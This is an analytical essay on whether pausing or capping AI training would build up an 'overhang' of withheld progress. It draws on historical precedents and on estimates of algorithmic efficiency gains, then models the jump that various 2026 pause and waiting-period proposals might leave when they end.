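Heninger found tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. After consulting Bean, who writes the naval history blog Naval Gazing, he decided not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, gave wrong dates for some well-known ships, and in places seemed to be off by a factor of ten. He concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two.

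Heninger doesn't name his source. Crisher and Souva cover exactly those years in *Power at Sea*, but they describe their measure as the tonnage of active warships, which doesn't match his complaint about support vessels and reserves. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends their data to 2025 and adds 20 variables, so someone could now repeat the comparison if the figures for the 1920s and 1930s are sound.

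Simple counts of ships avoid some of these problems, and they weaken the case for an overhang. The Naval Historical Center lists 39 active US battleships at the end of the First World War, 22 in July 1921 and 18 in July 1923, so most of the decline came before the treaty. Building also picked up before the treaties ended, but it rose sharply only after war broke out in Europe. In *Naval Ship Production, 1929-1941*, the figure for the Boston yard rises from one destroyer in the early 1930s to six by 1937, stays at six for two more years, and then reaches 13 and 18 in the two years to June 1941.

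Another participant in the discussion objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan, and that without the treaties or the war it would not have had more than 30 full-sized carriers in 1945. Heninger agreed that the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation. Tonnage measures how much a government chose to spend, so even perfect tonnage data would reveal little about stored technical progress.

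How navies behaved under the limits is more relevant to software. According to the first reader, American designers found ways to get better performance from ships of the permitted weight. These improvements were like better algorithms under a cap on computing, and the navy used them as they came instead of saving them for later. Among the other signatories, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty.

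### What came before the largest jumps

Heninger started from pauses and looked for jumps, while his colleagues had done the reverse. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, many in answer to questions on Facebook and Quora. It then studied 38 trends, of which 20 contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to more than a century. There were 88 such jumps, but only 20 were clear breaks from a well-defined trend.

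*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the largest clear jumps. Few of these events followed a long pause, as jumps often should if overhang were a common cause. Six came within about four years of the previous record in their series, including the atomic bomb and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918. War had brought more effort and money to both weapons.

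Two other technologies had long gaps with different causes. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and a much faster one followed eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support after the first cable failed. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, came 12 years after the last record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, but nobody had banned faster methods.

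An outside event interrupted only one of the ten, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the flight but suspended the contest during the First World War. Competitors assembled quickly after the war, and in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. In AI Impacts' data, the flight equalled roughly 350 years of progress at the previous rate.

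Grace explains most of this jump without the war. Aircraft had been getting faster every year, but their speed could not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance of at least 1,600 miles. When that happened, more than a decade of gains in speed entered the record at once, as gains in AI might after a very low cap on training runs was lifted. The war's effect is hard to separate, because the war delayed the contest but military spending also paid for the bomber.

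Grace also found that jumps tend to go with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, fast growth after a gap may often come from finding a better method rather than from working through a backlog.

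### Too few pauses for a base rate

Heninger thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed after a pause than leap ahead. The reader who raised the warships concluded from the same history that overhang would very probably follow a pause, and that examples of it are scarce only because pauses are scarce.

The objection is serious for any estimate based on counting. None of the several hundred graphs is a clear example, but most contain no pause from an outside cause, so they can't count as failures of the overhang claim. Suppose that three interruptions were fair tests and that none led to a full recovery. Three failures in a row would still happen one time in 20 even if 63% of all such pauses led to a full recovery. There may also be fewer than three fair tests, given the doubts about Prohibition and the navies.

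Heninger also offers reasons why overhang should be rare, and these don't all depend on the number of cases.

He argues that temporary bans tend to become permanent because the coalition that passed a ban usually still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. He cites a study of closely fought state referendums in which about 40% of the policies were still in force after a century, but that means most had ended, generally within a few decades. Wars and treaties also end more readily than domestic laws. His argument is about whether a pause will end, not what happens afterwards. If bans rarely end, we should expect few examples of overhang even if every lifted ban produced one, which is the critics' point. His observation that governments often lift bans only in part, as with recombinant DNA, is more helpful because a gradual release would spread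 out any recovery.

He also expects money and talent to leave. New technologies depend on investors' hopes, and a ban would drive investors and students elsewhere. Money might return soon after the ban ended, but skilled people would take longer. Their absence would make the recovery smaller, so his argument could be true even if there are few precedents. Nuclear power lost much of its workforce, but competitors for the Atlantic prize came back almost immediately. Neither field relied on venture capital, so the part of the argument that matters most for AI companies remains untested.

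His remaining reason has better support. Overhang requires the inputs to keep improving, which is less likely if much of the demand for them came from the halted technology. Record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, and during both world wars the armed forces paid for better engines while the civilian contests were suspended. Factoring later benefited in the same way from graphics processors that AI companies had bought for other purposes. But AI developers are among the main buyers of the chips they use, so a long halt would probably slow chip progress too. This applies less directly to algorithms, because researchers can often keep working on them with the machines they already have.

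Another reader suggested looking at important patents, which restrict the use of an invention until a known date. Prices and output after expiry could provide many more examples of a legal restriction ending suddenly. They would be milder tests than a ban, since the patent's owner can use and improve the invention all along.

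## AI training: how much algorithmic progress survives without larger runs

In chess and SAT solving, new programs kept much of their lead when people ran them on old computers. The corresponding test for AI is to train a model with new methods on an old budget. Researchers who tried this in 2025 and 2026 found that, at small budgets, efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 a year, similar to the rates for chess engines and solvers. The much faster rates usually quoted for AI seem to depend on training runs also growing.

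### Measuring progress by the computing it saves

Researchers usually measure training efficiency by fixing a score and finding how much computing it takes to train a model to reach it. OpenAI's 2020 study of image classifiers used the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019, newer networks could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training computing, which means efficiency improved by about 70% a year.

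*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, fitted a formula to hundreds of published models. The formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the number of parameters (adjustable values in the network), the amount of training text and the year. Any improvement not explained by parameters and text counts as algorithmic progress. By this measure, the computing needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The method can't show which innovations produced the gain.

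Later studies compared models by their test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at both whether models need less computing to reach a given ability and whether they reach greater ability with a given amount of computing. In an example of rising ability from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on a knowledge test after a similar amount of training, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year.

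Comparing a single pair of models can give a badly wrong estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold over a year.

Epoch AI collected the main estimates in February 2026, including one by Scher that also compares individual models.

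| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |

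The statistical estimates may also be biased. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the 2024 formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in a given year. If developers with better methods also train on more text, the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the text and understates progress, while it overstates progress if better methods let developers train on less. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when better methods were moderately correlated with more text, and as 93% when they were moderately correlated with less.

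Whitfill also has some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, loss falls much faster with extra text than the estimate's formula implies, so the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. Whitfill's first-pass correction divides the growth rate by nine, which would turn a threefold yearly gain into about 13%. The correction is probably too big, because later experiments found larger gains even in small runs.

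### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which changes made up the 22,000-fold gain. They swapped one design choice at a time in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Saving in computing |
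|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A better rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | 1.67-fold |
| A better way of marking word positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44-fold |
| A different function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05-fold |

These savings don't multiply. Four of the changes came into use after the first Transformer of 2017, and multiplying their individual savings gives a factor of 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, they measured a saving of only 1.33, or 2.7 using individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so putting one old part into it does more harm than going back to a complete old design.

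From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate savings multiply to 21.7, but the measured overall gain was 7.9. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data and other untested changes still leaves the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

### Two scaling curves

They next trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and they put the unavoidable part at 1.9. With *C* for the number of operations in a training run, the fitted curves are

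LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093).

The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as the compute budget grows. The table shows the loss on both curves and the compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer. The fits use runs above 10¹⁶ operations, so the first three rows are extrapolations to smaller budgets.

| Operations | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Computing the LSTM needs to catch up |
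|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.24 | 7.23 | about the same |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.48 | 6.20 | 2.6 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.82 | 5.37 | 6 times |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 90 times |

Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the Transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 2.4. At 10¹³ operations the Transformer has no lead, and below that the LSTM would be slightly ahead.

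Even at 10¹⁵ operations, one could easily mistake the Transformer's lead over the LSTM for better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off one commonly recommended setting cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's curve, that matches the gain from about eight times as much computing, which is more than the Transformer's whole advantage at that scale. At 10¹⁸ operations, such a setting could no longer close the gap.

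Another change was even harder to see in small runs. With a fixed budget, a developer must choose between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any budget increase into the network. In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that network and text should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, which is about 1% at 10¹⁹ operations, 22% at 10²⁰ and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², their estimate of the trend for notable models in 2023.

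At the same 2023 budget, moving from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule gives an extrapolated 352-fold gain. The changes they count that don't depend on scale together contribute a factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, and more than ten of those come from the two scale-dependent improvements. The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times their total. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the exponents might explain the difference.

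### What small models gained

For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithmic progress may be only about 20-fold, or 31% a year from 2012 to 2023. That rate is close to the estimates of 25% a year for chess software on 1990s hardware and 22% for mixed-integer solvers. The 20-fold total is also less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume for hardware over a decade. At their 2023 compute budget, which is below that of the year's largest runs, their total implies that software improved 2.1-fold a year.

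Most of the small-scale gain came from the Transformer. Someone who already had a Transformer in 2017 and never got a bigger budget would have gained little from the later design changes tested.

This makes past growth rates a poor guide to how much progress would accumulate during a pause. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. They assume that this design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The series' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because only the budget has changed and nobody has found a new method. The 63% annual gain would stop if budgets stopped growing.

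Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled every 7 months as compute budgets rose. If the budget had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, with nearly all of the gain coming from the Transformer.

### How far the extrapolation holds

Epoch AI's main reservation is that these experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying the results to 2023 requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total moved from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The same two changes supplied most of the gain in every version, so the conclusion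 about scale is more reliable than the total.

The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because nobody has spent years learning how to scale it up. Mixture-of-experts may introduce an error in the other direction. Forethought cites two other papers that found the advantage of mixture-of-experts over an ordinary Transformer grows with scale, with estimates of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. If those papers are right, even more of the progress depended on scale.

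The experiments also leave out what developers do after the main training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, has brought some of the largest recent gains. It needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Forethought therefore thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but knows of no clean measurement.

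### Better data

Some researchers think progress came mainly from training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, which has a nearly identical design but performs vastly better. Millidge credits larger datasets that match the tested skills much more closely, and notes that AI companies pay experts to write questions and worked answers. He offers this as a judgement from experience and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

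In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, newer data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Changing both together saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings gives 44-fold, so they overlap considerably, as the design changes did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

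The result is consistent with the evidence on scale, because small runs reveal little of the benefit of designs that depend on scale. Patel and Han add that much work on model design made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use within limits. Data quality, by contrast, may matter most to small models, which have less room for useless text. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small budgets and hurts at large ones.

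Data improvements raise less concern about an overhang than scale-dependent designs do. Developers under a cap could use data improvements immediately, and part of their benefit might shrink when larger runs resumed.

Some data gains also depend on a larger model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a bigger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Under a cap, developers could keep using the best model trained before the cap as a teacher, but they would not get a stronger one.

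### What a cap on training size would hide

During a pause that caps the size of training runs, researchers may overlook improvements whose benefit grows with scale, in which case none of these improvements accumulate. If researchers do find one in small runs, its full benefit will appear when the cap is lifted.

The gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is easy to miss in small training runs. Anyone limited to 10¹⁹ operations could have used the wrong rule indefinitely and lost about 1%. Reinforcement learning may be similar, as Epoch AI thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

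*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports early signs of this pattern from an experiment with two model sizes. Sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, was about half as efficient as the standard method at 50 million parameters and nearly equal to it at 110 million. A team testing only the smaller model would probably have dropped the idea.

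Small tests can also make a method look too good. Sanderson and colleagues classed three other changes as independent of scale, but together these changes cut the compute needed 3.5-fold in the smaller model and only 1.8-fold in the larger one. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some of the methods researchers stored up under a cap would therefore not help in larger runs.

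The Transformer is the best example of a discovery made at small scale that proved valuable later. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the 2017 paper that introduced it used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each run used one machine with eight graphics processors, which together had about a hundredth of the capacity of eight of Nvidia's later H100 chips. The Transformer's advantage was already at least 20-fold at that scale, so a cap on compute would have had to be far lower to hide it.

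Researchers can measure dependence on scale without large runs, much as the factoring teams used small simulations to plan a record. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference in exponents in three days on eight graphics processors, but they knew in hindsight which design to test and how to tune it. The next important method may overtake current ones only at 10²⁵ operations, and researchers would then have to use curves fitted to small runs to predict a crossing nobody has seen.

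If researchers found a method like the Transformer under a cap, the exponents allow a rough estimate of how much effective compute would jump when the cap rose. Raising the permitted run 100-fold would increase the method's advantage by 2.4 × 2.4, or about sixfold, so effective compute would grow about 600-fold instead of 100-fold. Software would account for less than 30% of that growth, counted in doublings, even with a change as large as the biggest of the past decade.

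A method that stayed hidden under the cap could still produce fast growth after the cap was lifted. Forethought points out that scale-dependent methods become easier to find as budgets rise. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one, and people would soon notice. A late discovery would also bring a larger immediate gain than an early one, though the gain would not come on the day the cap was lifted.

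### How much computing research needs

Whether discoveries would continue without larger runs depends partly on how much computing their experiments need. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used for the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more operations than GPT-2's training took, or with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently.

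Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count gives every innovation equal weight, although two changes accounted for nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. It also leaves out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether a method still helps in large models. On the other hand, researchers short of computing would probably have designed experiments that needed less of it.

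The computing used for these innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. At that rate, the typical innovation of 2028 would use 10²⁴ operations. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so research teams were choosing to spend more, though it is less clear whether they needed to.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers' work can replace computing, using estimates of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In a model where all research computing is equally useful, this implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58 (anything above 1 means that one can largely replace the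 other).

In the other model, useful experiments must be near the size of the largest training run. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, but the companies kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity is then about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the 27 observations which model is right, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with final training runs taking 10% of research and development computing and experiments the other 90%. The reports may define training differently.

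If near-frontier experiments are essential to algorithmic progress, a cap on run size might speed up that progress at the permitted size. Full-sized experiments would stop growing, so a company whose total computing kept growing could run more of them every year, though it would learn nothing about larger runs. A limit on total research computing would prevent this speedup.

Such a limit could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including staff and computing, have both tripled each year. In the simplest model consistent with this, a constant research effort adds the same amount of efficiency each year. Efficiency would then rise about 3.2-fold over two years if effort stayed constant, compared with ninefold if effort kept tripling. The overhang argument assumes that research continues at its earlier speed,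 which may require research budgets to keep growing as fast as before.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could provide some of that extra effort, because a cap on training would leave existing models available. Cunningham and colleagues collected several signs that AI already speeds up research. Technical workers in one survey said it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and the reported figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 4 times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex program completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

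Higher research productivity doesn't guarantee that AI progress will keep accelerating. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many test scores into one number. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating, without growth in staff or computing, if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since coding agents arrived is 9%, below that threshold, though it appears to be rising. The calculation assumes that a better algorithm and a bigger budget raise ability equally, which would not hold for algorithmic improvements that depend on scale.

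*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more open to an acceleration driven by software alone. It cites estimates that doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which would be enough to sustain the acceleration if AI systems could do all the research. But it reports that limited data point the other way if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A cap would hold those runs at a fixed size, so automated researchers might avoid this bottleneck if they looked for methods that work below the cap.

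Better data may be the easiest target for automated researchers. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that they could test many data improvements by training models on different collections and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could make progress only as fast as they could divide up the work and recombine the results.

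## What the evidence implies for AI pauses and slowdowns

Proposals to slow AI differ greatly in how much progress could accumulate while they are in force. Some would stop large training runs, others would restrict research, and several from 2026 would only delay the use of finished models. We can use the rates from earlier sections to estimate how big a jump each kind might produce when it ends and how much time it would leave for safety work.

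### What each proposal withholds

In the best-known proposal, an open letter published in March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or to chip production, so the overhang argument fits this kind of pause best.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The statement does not withhold any progress for now, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want to prepare for later coordination, not to change the pace today. IFP, a US think tank, supports some preparation but finds the word "pacing" vague enough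 to cover many different policies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed one such policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a five-part law. One part is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. A company that finished a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Training and research with older models could continue.

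Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pre-training (the main training run) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The strictest text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, also wants to slow research, and its plan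 would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Few proposals would stop chip production. Scher and colleagues discuss shutting down the chip supply chain, in which case a country that broke the agreement might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose to track chips instead so that people can keep using today's AI systems.

So far, governments have withheld only the release of models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic later restored access to the same models, so this episode can't show whether a longer halt would end in a jump in capabilities.

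| Proposal | What it withholds | What continues | What could accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | Research and chip production | Software and hardware |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large runs and much AI research | Chip production, use of existing models | Mainly hardware |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of new models in AI research | Training, research with older models | Very little |
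| Halt to release | Public access | Everything inside the company | Unreleased models |

### Why a pause might backfire

In 2023, OpenAI argued for reaching advanced AI soon, while there was less spare computing power, and then moving gradually from human-level AI to something far more powerful (a "slow takeoff"). On this view, a pause would delay the transition until there was much more spare computing power.

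Opponents of a pause developed the argument later that year. They compared safety work to debugging, in which a developer notices a fault, tries a correction and checks the result. Such work needs a series of systems, each only a little stronger than the last. During a pause, researchers could study only the old models. If a jump followed, they would face a much stronger model without having worked on any in between.

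They also expected a real pause to leave out chips, because chips have so many other uses that governments would find them hard to restrict. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. Existing models would get better too, since cheaper computing would let them run longer on each problem.

AI Impacts listed a sudden end to the pause as one of its conditions for a jump, and opponents of a pause gave a reason to expect it to end suddenly. They argued that countries outside the agreement would keep advancing, and that as those countries caught up, pressure to lift the restrictions would grow until there was no time for an orderly phase-out. A pause would also give weaker companies time to learn what the leaders already know, so more competitors might be ready to start large training runs on the day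 it ended.

Critics of this argument doubt that a rapid increase in training is likely, that it would be very large, or that it would be as harmful as opponents of a pause think. In 2023 nobody had spent a billion dollars on one training run, although several companies could have afforded it, so cost was probably not the main limit on size. If so, cheaper chips alone would not have made the first run after a pause much larger. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that a pause would reduce investment, and so reduce the stock of unused progress. Heninger searched for historical precedents and found no clear case of full recovery after a halt imposed from outside.

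This is mostly a disagreement about quantities, and the answer will differ from one proposal to another.

### A model with four inputs

Suppose all frontier training stops for *T* years. Let *g* be the usual yearly gain from better software, *s* the share of research that continues, and *h* the yearly growth during the pause in the hardware available for one run. The first run afterwards then has more effective compute than the last run before the pause by a factor of

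*J* = *g*^(*sT*) × *h*^*T*.

The share *s* appears in the exponent because stopping part of the research has the same effect as losing part of the time. If half of the research continues, software makes one ordinary year of progress during a two-year pause. Without a pause, effective compute would have grown by a factor of (*g* × *h*₀)^*T*, where *h*₀ is the normal yearly growth in the size of the largest run.

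The model is biased towards a large jump because it assumes that researchers find every method they normally would have and that each one works at full scale. If nobody could train large models, many methods might go undiscovered or fail at full scale.

For short halts, we can ignore hardware growth and assume that all research continues. The table shows how much software progress would accumulate during a halt at two rates from the range of AI efficiency estimates.

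| Length of halt | Threefold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six weeks | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 60 days | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 90 days | 1.31 | 1.76 |

Even the largest figure is within the ordinary variation between companies, such as the roughly fivefold difference in training compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5. A 60 to 90 day halt is therefore too short for a dangerous amount of withheld algorithmic progress to accumulate.

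Amodei's waiting period should store even less progress than the table suggests, because it doesn't stop training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a similar proposal. A company could not use a new model internally, except for safety tests, until a fixed number of days after it registers the model with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The company could keep training the model throughout, since "delaying training results in an algorithmic overhang". Blocking training would also encourage companies to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing.

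### Delaying training and delaying use

Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to the case in the table, because pre-training waits while research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and more than 90% of the lost time is recovered. He thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. This is a forecast, but it supports the part of the overhang argument that a short halt in training achieves little lasting delay if research and hardware continue.

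The 14-day wait does better despite being shorter. Lifland estimates that if the company used it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

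Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same underlying model as Lifland, so their results are not independent of Lifland's. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

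A repeated wait probably causes more delay than a single training halt because it slows research. Each new model starts helping later, so its successor also arrives later, and there is no stock of finished improvements to make up the lost time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. If a company gave up all such help, *s* would fall to about a half. If it only waited to use its newest model, it would lose just that model's advantage over the previous one, so *s* would fall less.

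### Pauses of two and five years

For longer pauses, hardware matters as much as software. The next table assumes, as in the invented example in the first section, that software improves threefold and run size grows fourfold each year, so ordinary progress is twelvefold a year. The remaining delay is how far the field is behind the no-pause path just after the jump.

| Research continuing | Yearly hardware growth | Jump after two years | Remaining delay | Jump after five years | Remaining delay |
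|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4-fold | 144-fold | none | 249,000-fold | none |
| 100% | 2-fold | 36-fold | 0.6 years | 7,800-fold | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 2-fold | 12-fold | 1.0 years | 500-fold | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 5-fold | 1.3 years | 58-fold | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 1.7 years | 6-fold | 4.3 years |

The first row shows the full overhang claim, in which the pause causes no lasting delay. A hardware growth rate of 1.3 represents chips becoming cheaper while spending on them does not rise. The last row is roughly what a treaty with effective research restrictions might achieve if chips kept improving.

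The share of lost time that the field recovers depends on the rates, not on the length of the pause. In the third row, it is half after both the two-year and the five-year pause. But the jump at the end of a pause grows exponentially with the pause's length, from 12-fold after two years to 500-fold after five. A longer pause therefore gains more time but ends with a much bigger jump.

When all research continues, software accounts for a factor of 9 over two years and 243 over five at a threefold yearly gain, or 100 and 100,000 at a tenfold gain. The evidence from earlier sections points to lower figures. At small, fixed training budgets, efficiency grew only 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, which would give a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 over two years and 4 to 10 over five. If research effort stops growing, the simple model by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar factor of 6.5 over five years, even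 at the threefold rate.

AI assistance is the main reason to distrust these lower figures. If it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. The historical rates from chess, solvers and factoring don't reflect research done largely by AI systems.

A total halt to training is also an extreme case. A cap at the old maximum size would shrink the 36-fold jump in the second row to the factor of 4 from hardware, plus any extra benefit new methods have at larger scale.

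How long a pause could last depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The five-year column therefore applies only if an agreement covers nearly the whole world.

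### Whether any capability would arrive earlier

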